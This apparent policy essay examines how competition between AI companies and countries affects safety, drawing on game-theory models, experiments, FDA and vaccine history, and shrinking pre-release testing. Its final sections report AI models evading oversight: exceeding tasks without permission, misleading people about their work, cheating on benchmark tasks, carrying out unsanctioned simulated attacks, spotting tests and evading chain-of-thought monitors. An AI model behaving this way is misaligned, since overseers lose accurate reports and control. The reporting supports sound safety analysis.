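Requiring more safety work doesn't slow the race in this model. When Gan requires every company to put 25% of its compute into safety, racing companies put the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. The risk falls from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%.

Better safety research has a similar effect. If companies learned 25% more from each month of it, the risk would fall to 63% at an unchanged speed. But they would respond by going faster, so the risk would fall only to 66%. This is risk compensation again, though about three quarters of the benefit remains.

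Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits but did not agree to limit their speed. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster as it did before. But the model does not include an auditor who can stop a training run, and Gan says it can't be used to predict how well the audits will work. Audits that regularly delayed new models would affect speed as well as safety effort, so his conclusion would not apply to them.

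A single company that slows down reduces the risk about a quarter as much as a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two lower theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If it cuts its share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did the same. The companies could not solve this by promising each other to go slowly, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

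Even the modest response from competitors is uncertain. Gan's formulas imply that mild restraint by one company makes the other two speed up if the prize is less than three times a company's other value, and slow down if it is more. In the baseline, the prize is exactly three times that value.

If every company published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and in the model the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule. But Gan leaves out that published findings would also reach Chinese developers. A government trying to preserve a national lead would therefore probably forbid this openness, even though it would slow the race among its own companies.

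### Splitting the industry among more companies

Gan's racing risk is 53% with two companies instead of three, and 81% with four or five. Each additional company gives the others one more competitor to take the prize from and reduces the share of the total loss that any one company counts.

In those calculations, every new company brings its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead holds the industry's total resources fixed and lets each company divide its share between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the same resources among more companies still makes the race faster and more dangerous, because each company puts a larger part of its share into speed.

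They also find that above a critical number of companies, every company keeps racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a company that drops out suffers from a catastrophe just as much as one that stays in, so it may as well stay and hope to win. Safety-minded American companies say something similar about their own position. This reasoning can be right for each company and still leave all of them worse off than if they had stopped together.

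Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few companies, because they spend some of the resources on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. So if a government gives its companies more chips to beat China, the effect on safety depends partly on how many companies it supplies.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by one company. In their model, if a company can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may be better off. The two models give different results because the competitors' response depends on the details of the prize, which nobody has measured. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also suggest a publicly funded project that puts safety ahead of speed, which could make private companies more cautious.

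### When competitors hold back without a rule

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said "I think so." Amodei agreed but added that such a deal would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange and ask why coordination should be so hard if both men mean what they say.

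Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, gives a fuller answer using a model in which two companies can each change speed at any time, from a standstill to a fixed maximum. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and public institutions, rises at a constant fraction of that maximum speed. A disaster that would end both companies' profits is possible only if at least one company is above the threshold, and it generally becomes more likely the further the leading company has gone. Each company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its competitor's.

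Call the safety threshold's speed g, the growth in profit from a company's own progress α, and the loss from its competitor's progress β. What the companies do depends on how dangerous it is to race from the threshold:

- If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), they race. Both earn more by racing together than by keeping to the safe pace together, so pacing cannot last.
- If the danger is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either outcome can last. Both would earn more by pacing, but a company that expects its competitor to race does better to race as well.
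- If the danger is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing breaks down, because a company would gain by slowing down for a while even against a competitor that never slows. Pacing can last.

In one numerical example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of maximum speed, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The danger is 0.9, between the two boundaries, so either outcome is possible. A leader that slows down while its competitor keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than one that races from the start. That loss is enough to keep a dangerous race going, even though both companies would prefer to pace. Katzke and Futerman see the same trust dilemma between Washington and Beijing, but here it arises between two companies that care only about profit.

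Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at 90% of maximum speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because the companies would give up little growth by keeping to the safe pace. This is more encouraging than Gan's result that companies respond to better safety research by racing harder. It also depends on the assumption, favourable to racing, that safety advances at the same rate however hard the companies race. If racing took people and compute away from safety work, as critics say it does, safety progress (g) would slow and pacing would become harder.

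The leader's choice also depends on where it starts. A leader only a little above the threshold may pause and wait for safety to catch up, but one far above it races forever because waiting would mean giving up too much. A plan to race now and slow down later could fail because racing might carry the leader past the point where it would still choose to stop.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and a competitor may learn what a model can do only on release. Suppose the gap between internal use and release is six months, and safety advances at half of maximum speed. A company that breaks the agreement can then build a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before its competitor notices, and it keeps that lead. When the danger is in the middle range, companies keep pacing only if the gap is short enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*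 suggests that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the gap.

The earlier paper covers the case in which a company that stops can't start again. If each company sees at once when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite point, but if they find out slowly, they may both race until disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also let each company suspect that its competitor is a type that will never stop. When that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, faster detection can backfire, because each company would rather wait and see whether the other stops first.

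Fudenberg and Koh note in both papers that the players could be countries instead of companies. In that case, the common claim that China will race whatever America does is dangerous if wrong, because believing it can be enough to prevent a pause that both sides would have kept.

### A lead over China

All of the company models can produce a race without China. In Gan's model, three companies reach a 75% risk when they compete only with one another, and a longer American lead over China would not change any number in his formula for the required reduction.

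Competition among American companies also limits how large the safety differential can be. If it raises the risk from an American victory to 75%, the risk from a Chinese victory can be at most 25 points higher, however careless Chinese developers are. Under the 6% rule, it could be up to 94 points higher. On Gan's numbers, slowing the race among American companies could therefore increase the safety differential more than any plausible worsening of China's safety record.

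An advocate of racing can reply that American companies could never adopt such a slow rule while China kept going. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) tests this objection by adding a foreign follower to the same model. The follower is six months behind and gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader at full speed, so the model assumes the leader is more careful. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from picking up the leader's methods. The follower has less left to learn from the leader as it catches up, so a leader that stopped completely would stay ahead for 12 months. The six- and twelve-month figures also come from the AI Futures Project, which estimated that the American lead is about four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

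The reply is largely correct. Under the 0.06% rule, the follower would overtake the American companies after about 13.6 months. The American companies would need to put at least 0.85% of their compute into capability research to stay ahead until the end of the takeoff. The best constant share that keeps the lead is 2.5%, which leaves a 57% chance of catastrophe somewhere in the world.

The table gives that worldwide risk for several policies, both when the first country to finish the takeoff can prevent a catastrophe in the other (middle column) and when it can't (last column).

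| Policy | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both countries finish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader uses the 2.5% research share, follower races | 57% | 83% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research, follower races | 29% | 94% |
| Leader keeps its monthly risk under a ceiling, follower races | 97% | 99% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

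When both countries race and the first to finish ends the danger, 67 of the 80 points come from the leader's own models and 13 from the follower's. A government that considered only the follower's carelessness would therefore miss most of the problem. The leader learns about safety twice as fast, but it reaches dangerous levels of capability first and spends more time there.

The pause does much better than the constant 2.5% share because the leader moves its research compute into safety early. The ceiling on monthly risk makes things worse because it slows the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower catches up at that point. Without a foreign rival, the same ceiling would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 65%.

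In this model, a lead over China is useful because it gives the leader up to 12 months in which to pause. But in the table, the whole country pauses. In the model of three companies, none has a reason to pause on its own, since it would lose ground to the other two. An American lead improves safety only if the government, or an agreement that binds every leading company, makes the companies use it to pause. And if the winner can't stop the loser's project, a year's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

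Gan also asks whether both countries could agree to pause, assuming a prisoner's dilemma in which either side could advance in secret. Monitoring can sustain such an agreement by removing the incentive to cheat, and at the start this takes only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. This supports Katzke and Futerman's hope that imperfect verification could suffice, although at that rate a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

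The agreement also weakens over time. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme started at the beginning would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, while one started two years in would need less than 6. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and by about month 19 it costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to about month 32, and doubling it would prevent an agreement.

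Gan made up the payoffs behind these dates and assumed milder risks than in the rest of his scenario. With the scenario's 80% risk from a race, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than start racing again, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Monitoring is too expensive by month 10.4, so the agreement could hold for a little over four months.

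## Evidence from outside the AI industry on haste and quality

The models so far assume that people give up some care when it helps them finish first. Evidence on whether real people do this comes from an online race game, biologists competing to publish, American drug reviewers working to deadlines, and the COVID-19 vaccines of 2020.

### The model behind the race game

The game is based on a model that *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) used to study when a race needs regulation. Companies move through development steps toward a large prize, working either safely or unsafely in each round. Unsafe work is faster by a factor s and saves the cost of precautions, but it can cause a setback that wipes out the company's gains. A company that is always unsafe has a setback with probability p, and one that is unsafe half the time has half that risk.

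Some companies always work safely, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. The companies tend to imitate the competitors earning the most, so successful strategies spread. The teams in the 2013 model instead calculate their best strategy.

When the race is short and the prize dwarfs any income along the way, the results come down to two thresholds. If every company is unsafe, prizes arrive s times as fast, but a company keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. The companies therefore earn more when all are unsafe than when all are safe if

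s·(1 − p) > 1

Unsafe work can spread even when this condition fails. Suppose half the companies are safe and half are unsafe. A safe company wins half its races against safe opponents and none against unsafe ones. An unsafe company wins all its races against safe opponents and half against unsafe ones, which is three times as many wins, and it finishes s times as fast. Unsafe work therefore spreads if

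3s·(1 − p) > 1

If unsafe work is 50% faster, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the companies earn more if they all work unsafely, not counting any harm to the public. Above 78%, the danger is great enough that they work safely without regulation. Between the two, they would all earn more by working safely, but unsafe work still becomes the norm.

In a very long race, regular income matters more than the final prize, and safe strategies can win out even at a risk of 60%, a level at which unsafe work would dominate a short race. Believing that the finish is near can therefore make companies less careful, even if nothing else has changed.

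### What people did in the game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which 340 people completed an online game in pairs, each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

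In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

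These rules imply the following average earnings for one player in a nine-round game.

| How the two players behave | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe once, opponent always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Safe, opponent Unsafe once | 9 | 9 | 9 |

At the two higher risk levels, both players do much better by staying Safe than by always choosing Unsafe. But either player can nearly double their earnings by choosing Unsafe just once more than the other. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model face a similar temptation to be slightly less careful than a close competitor.

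Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had wrongly predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%. The 2019 thresholds also suggest safer play at 90%, although they don't strictly apply to this game. A separate test of how much participants liked gambling didn't predict their choices in the race.

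The opponent's previous move mattered more. A player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe had about a 70% chance when the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

The evidence for the finding in the title, that people cut safety more when they are behind, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe fell by about a quarter for each step that player was ahead, so players who were behind took more risks. This effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.11). After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, the pattern disappeared, and those who were ahead were if anything slightly less careful. Cause and effect are hard to separate because people who like choosing Unsafe also tend to get ahead. The researchers had not planned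 any of these analyses of position and past moves in advance.

If players who are behind do cut safety more, that supports the case for a lead. But there is stronger evidence that players take more risks when their opponent does, so a lead probably protects the leader's caution best when the follower isn't taking big risks.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition makes people less careful than they would be alone. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who caused it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt people who had no part in the decision, so AI developers should be more tempted to take risks. But a company's executives have lawyers, employees and their own lives to think about, and might be more cautious than participants playing for £2.

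### Biologists racing to publish

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists doing their real jobs. These scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The archive also scores each structure on measures such as how detailed the experimental data are, so Hill and Stein could measure quality separately from the importance of the protein.

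They couldn't observe how worried each team was about competitors, but they expected the most promising proteins to attract the most competition. They therefore ranked proteins by how often others would be likely to cite their structures, predicting this from what scientists knew before starting, such as which organism a protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. The chance that several teams were working on a protein at once rose from about 6% near the bottom of this ranking (the 10th percentile) to about 10% near the top (the 90th).

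Teams finished the promising structures about two and a half months faster, compared with a typical time of 1.8 years. The quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the difference between an average structure and one in the bottom quarter.

Controlling for the size of the protein, since promising proteins might be harder to work on, reduced the effect on quality by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups cared less about being first, and published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins instead of rushing them. The quality of their work also fell as proteins became more promising, but much less steeply. For the least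 promising proteins, the two kinds of team differed little in quality.

| Comparison | Time taken | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promising and unpromising proteins, ordinary laboratories | About 2.5 months faster | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern in structural-genomics groups | Over 4 months faster | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human proteins, which attract more competition, and other proteins | About 2 months faster | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
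| Structures that several teams were known to be working on, and others | About 5 months faster | No detectable difference |

The last row fits the theory poorly. When Hill and Stein directly compared structures that had been in a race with those that had not, the raced ones were completed faster but were no worse. Their explanation is that scientists hurry because they fear competitors, whether or not any exist, so a record of actual races is a poor measure of the pressure they felt. This is plausible, and it also helps explain how a rise of only four percentage points in actual races could accompany such a large drop in quality.

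A survey experiment supports their explanation. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those who imagined a promising one put the chance of a competitor at 72%, and those who imagined a less promising one put it at 57%, both far above the actual rate of races in the archive. Hill and Stein also randomly varied the chance of a competitor in a question about how long a project would take. The biologists expected to finish in 17 months when the chance was below 10% and in 11 months when it was above 90%.

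The scientists planned to reduce their care much less than their time. Their average score on a list of six checks, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis, fell by only 3.4%. Plans to repeat or add experiments fell by 5% to 10%. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers across several fields gave broadly similar results. Cutting a project's time by a third may therefore not reduce care by as much, because people can also work longer hours or drop other projects. But the survey covered only whether scientists would do each check, not how thoroughly, and some may not have wanted to admit they would skip one.

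This is the best evidence of the four that competition itself lowers quality, and its setting has much in common with AI development. In both, skilled teams choose their own standards, being first brings a large reward, and outsiders may not notice shortcuts until later. It also suggests that a developer could hurry because it wrongly believes a rival is close, as the United States did when it believed the Soviet Union led in missiles.

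A mistake in AI could have much worse consequences, though, because nobody could repair a catastrophe by repeating the work more carefully. Other scientists eventually redid many of the rushed structures, which closed about three quarters of the gap in quality. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, which is wasteful but bearable.

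### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine can be sold in the United States. In 1992, Congress let it collect fees from drugmakers in return for meeting review deadlines. The FDA had to decide on 90% of applications on time, and the deadlines eventually became 6 months for the most important drugs and 10 months for most others. If it was late too often, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

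Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals clustered just before these deadlines. Among important drugs still under review, approval was about 8 times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about 12 times as likely as in the eighth. This peak did not exist before the deadlines were introduced.

Researchers and the FDA disagree about whether the rush to meet deadlines let through more dangerous drugs. In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14% of drugs approved close to a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or its label gained a "black box", the FDA's strongest warning. The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce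 the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. An FDA official added that the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline, so the suspect group wasn't unusual.

Carpenter admitted to some errors but said the FDA's own records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports his corrected rates as 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others. The ratio between the rates fell to 3, from nearly 5. These rates represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a handful could change the result noticeably. Carpenter also counted just 28% of the drugs as close to a deadline, which is hard to reconcile with the official's "vast majority", so the two sides evidently disagreed about basic facts as well as statistics.

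The 2012 article analysed 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, how new the treatment was and how experienced the company was. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli re-examined the question and found the link neither robust nor statistically significant. They argued that Carpenter and colleagues had made clear errors in their data and left out obvious confounding variables. Nardinelli had a stake in the dispute as an FDA economist, but that doesn't invalidate the criticism.

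Difficulty is a possible confounder, since drugs with puzzling evidence may take longer to review, end up near the deadline, and cause more trouble later whatever the reviewers do. But difficulty can't easily explain the whole effect, because the comparison group also included drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, and some of those were presumably the most puzzling of all. The studies provide some evidence that deadlines reduce safety, but they are a weak basis for estimating by how much.

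The dispute is also only about which drugs caused problems. Even if Carpenter is right, the deadlines could still have saved lives overall by getting good medicines to patients sooner. People who want AI to arrive quickly make a similar argument about its medical benefits, but that argument is harder to apply when the possible harm is a catastrophe that would also destroy the benefits.

A competitor's expected release date can put pressure on an AI company much as a deadline does, but the FDA's review deadlines are more like those of an outside auditor who must finish before a planned release. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that deadlines mainly reduce the time for the last stage of a review, when officials settle the warnings on the label and plan how to manage a drug's risks. The deadlines came with money for more staff, so if the effect is real, extra staff did not fully make up for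 the lost flexibility. Harvard News Office (2008) quotes Carpenter as recommending more flexible timing and stable growth in the FDA's resources. An AI auditor would likewise need enough staff and permission to finish late, and its income shouldn't depend on giving approval in time for the release.

### COVID-19 vaccines in 2020

New vaccines usually take years to develop. The FDA authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that speed must reduce safety.

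Companies saved much of the time by overlapping steps they usually take one after another. Pfizer and BioNTech combined the early and late stages of testing into one continuous trial. Several companies started making doses in bulk before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The American government's Operation Warp Speed took on much of the financial risk by paying for factories and ordering hundreds of millions of doses in advance. If a vaccine had failed its trial, the government would have lost the money it spent on those doses, but patients would have been no less safe.

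Pfizer and Moderna ran large trials of their COVID-19 vaccines despite the rush, with about 44,000 participants in Pfizer's main trial and about 30,000 in Moderna's. The trials produced results quickly partly because the virus was spreading so fast. Pfizer's final analysis needed only 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 of them in people who had received a placebo.

Money could not shorten the wait for side effects to appear. In October 2020, the FDA told companies that at least half the participants in a trial had to be two months past their last dose before it would consider an emergency authorisation. This rule made an authorisation before the November election very unlikely, and the White House resisted it, but the FDA published it anyway. Russia had approved its own vaccine, Sputnik V, in August without waiting for a large trial. The FDA did not lower its standards in response, whereas the leader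 in several of the race models would have done so.

The later safety record was good but not perfect. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines caused rare cases of heart inflammation, mostly in young men. In April 2021, American officials paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after finding six cases of an unusual clotting disorder among nearly 7 million doses, and the FDA later restricted its use. Haste doesn't explain why the trials missed the clotting disorder. At that rate, only about 0.02 cases would be expected among the roughly 22,000 people who received the vaccine in Johnson & Johnson's main trial, so a slower trial of the same size would almost certainly have missed it too.

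Hill and Stein also think that time pressure probably caused at least one mistake. In one of its trials, AstraZeneca accidentally gave some participants half a dose instead of a full one, which made the results harder to trust. They note that the company could have corrected the study only by enrolling new people and starting again. The FDA never authorised the vaccine, although other countries used it widely. American patients were protected because the companies could not decide for themselves whether the evidence was good enough.

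The vaccine programme therefore suggests that speed need not reduce safety when money can pay for parallel work and an outside body can still refuse approval. An AI developer could partly meet the first condition by paying several teams to test a model for different dangers at the same time, and by building data centres while the tests run. But hiring more people wouldn't shorten a test that needs months of observation, or ensure a solution to a scientific problem that nobody knows how to solve.

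The FDA's job was also easier than an AI regulator's would be. Doctors can observe infections and side effects, so the FDA knew what to count. A developer testing whether a very capable model would escape human control has no equally good measure, and the model might behave differently during a test. Officials could also stop using a vaccine after six bad reactions. They might not have a comparable chance to react to an AI system that could overpower its makers.

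Coming second also hurt a vaccine company less than it might hurt an AI developer. Governments had ordered doses from several companies, so more than one could succeed, and the two-month rule applied to all of them. Each company could wait for the safety data knowing that its American competitors had to wait too, whereas an AI company that delays a model on its own has no such assurance.

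## How long AI companies test models before release

No American agency can block the release of an AI model the way the FDA could block a vaccine. Each company decides how long to test a new model and whether the results are good enough to release it. If competition makes developers less careful, shorter tests are one of the first signs to look for.

Testing has become shorter since 2023, at least at OpenAI, the company about which there is the most public evidence. It is harder to tell how much this has reduced safety. The evidence about why testing became shorter points mostly to competition with other American companies and only occasionally to competition with China.

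### From six months to a few days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside specialists tried to make it behave harmfully. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had spent six months on safety, but gave the figure as eight months in its system card, a document that describes a model's risks and how the developer tested for them. In the system card, OpenAI also warned that racing could weaken safety standards. It had asked forecasters how to keep GPT-4 from speeding up the industry, and one of their suggestions was to delay the release by another six months.

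OpenAI tested GPT-4o for the most serious risks in about a week before launching it in May 2024. Employees told the Washington Post that July that the company had pressed its safety team to finish before the launch date, and one said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the testing took nine days and that executives chose the date to get ahead of Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, the day before the conference began.

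The GPT-4o system card came out in August, almost three months after the model. It gave GPT-4o a medium rating for its ability to persuade people, the highest rating at which OpenAI's rules allowed a release. So OpenAI's hurry doesn't seem to have led it to release a model that its rules prohibited. But according to the Journal, staff finished part of the analysis after the launch, too late for a worse result to have prevented it.

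In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models, and that some testers had less than a week with o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. If that is right, a test of a few days could have missed them.

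OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Financial Times also reported complaints that the company ran some tests on earlier versions of its models instead of the versions it released. OpenAI said the earlier versions were basically identical to the final ones. That may often be true, but a late round of training can change how a model behaves, so someone has to check that the final version behaves the same way.

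METR, an outside testing group, wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time. It had longer to test GPT-5 that summer, about four weeks, so testing time has not fallen with every release.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, but didn't publish its model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, until April 16. In 2023, the company had promised the White House that it would report on the safety of major new models. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. The delay doesn't prove that the tests were late or short, but people used the model for three weeks before outsiders could read what Google had found.

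| Model | Release | Reported time | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 to 8 months | All safety work after training |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 7 to 9 days | OpenAI's own tests for the most serious risks |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week | Access for some testers |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 4 weeks | METR's access |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Several weeks | Selected customers trying out its performance |
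| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 27 days | From the announcement of a safety delay to release |

The figures measure different things, so they can't be combined to show a trend. The six months for GPT-4 included work to fix problems, while the week for GPT-4o covered only one set of tests. But the employees and testers who complained in 2024 and 2025 had done the same kind of work under both schedules, so they were comparing similar work.

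### The pace in 2026

Companies now release models much more often than they did in 2023. According to Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two more GPT-6 models later that month, and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17.

If a single team had tested Google's four models one after another, it would have had about 12 days for each. But companies can test several models at once, start before training ends, and concentrate on the changes when a new model differs little from the last one. The pace is harder on outside testers, because the same few organisations examine models from several companies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists two outside evaluations of alignment, by the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research.

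Outside testers' access has improved in some ways. METR (2026) received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol before release, which addresses the complaint about testing earlier versions. It also received a "railfree" version and could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published.

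METR's main result, a measure of how well the model did on a set of software tasks, was hard to interpret because the model often cheated, for example by finding the expected answers instead of solving the problem. The score depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating. An extra month would have let METR examine each attempt more closely, but it would not have settled how cheating should affect the score.

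GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a company adding time before a release. In early August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached "critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety framework. The framework required stronger safeguards at that level. OpenAI slowed the model's development and informed the White House, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7. It released the model 27 days later. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a leading company slowing a model over cyber concerns.

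After that summer's incidents with AI agents, OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run for such models was still on hold on August 18, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*. Anthropic did not pause its training, saying its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of the two companies that "neither is stopping."

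### Why testing time is a weak measure

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra looked much safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One test measured how often a model facing a very hard task went beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, and its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with the older model. No human team could have read that many tasks in 27 days, so automation lets a company test more in less time.

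On September 28, less than four weeks after the release, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct, because the tests put the model in different situations, but a customer who had seen only the 0% would have misjudged how the model behaved elsewhere. OpenAI had already amended its system card on September 9. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now states that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

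The problem is worse when models can detect that they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it is uncertain how it would act outside one. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that tests will become more misleading over time, so a new model that only matches its predecessor's scores is probably less safe. This is a little too strong as a general rule, since developers also improve their tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe a related difficulty at METR, where measuring what models can do is getting harder.

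Testers may therefore learn less from a month with a 2026 model than they did from a month with GPT-4, even though they now run far more tests. It would be more useful to know how many hours experts spent on each model, whether they tested the final version, whether they could delay the release, and how many serious faults were found only after release. Companies don't publish this information in a consistent form, and AI has no public archive comparable to the one Hill and Stein used to measure the quality of rushed work.

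### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. That decision is the strongest single piece of evidence against the claim that competition makes companies release unsafe models.

The model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to go beyond its assigned task without asking permission and to mislead people about what it had or hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

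OpenAI had good commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra anyway. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. The company's annual developer conference was the next day. OpenAI also had no comfortable lead. Willison (2026) quotes a September ranking by Artificial Analysis that put GPT-6 Astra five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind a new model from Meta. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that the research group Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a company this close to its competitors will give up most of its caution.

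The delay was short. OpenAI released the next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. The original release was planned for October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra. The two Astra releases were 75 days apart, less than half the time OpenAI had spent on safety work for GPT-4. In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, and published safety documentation for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

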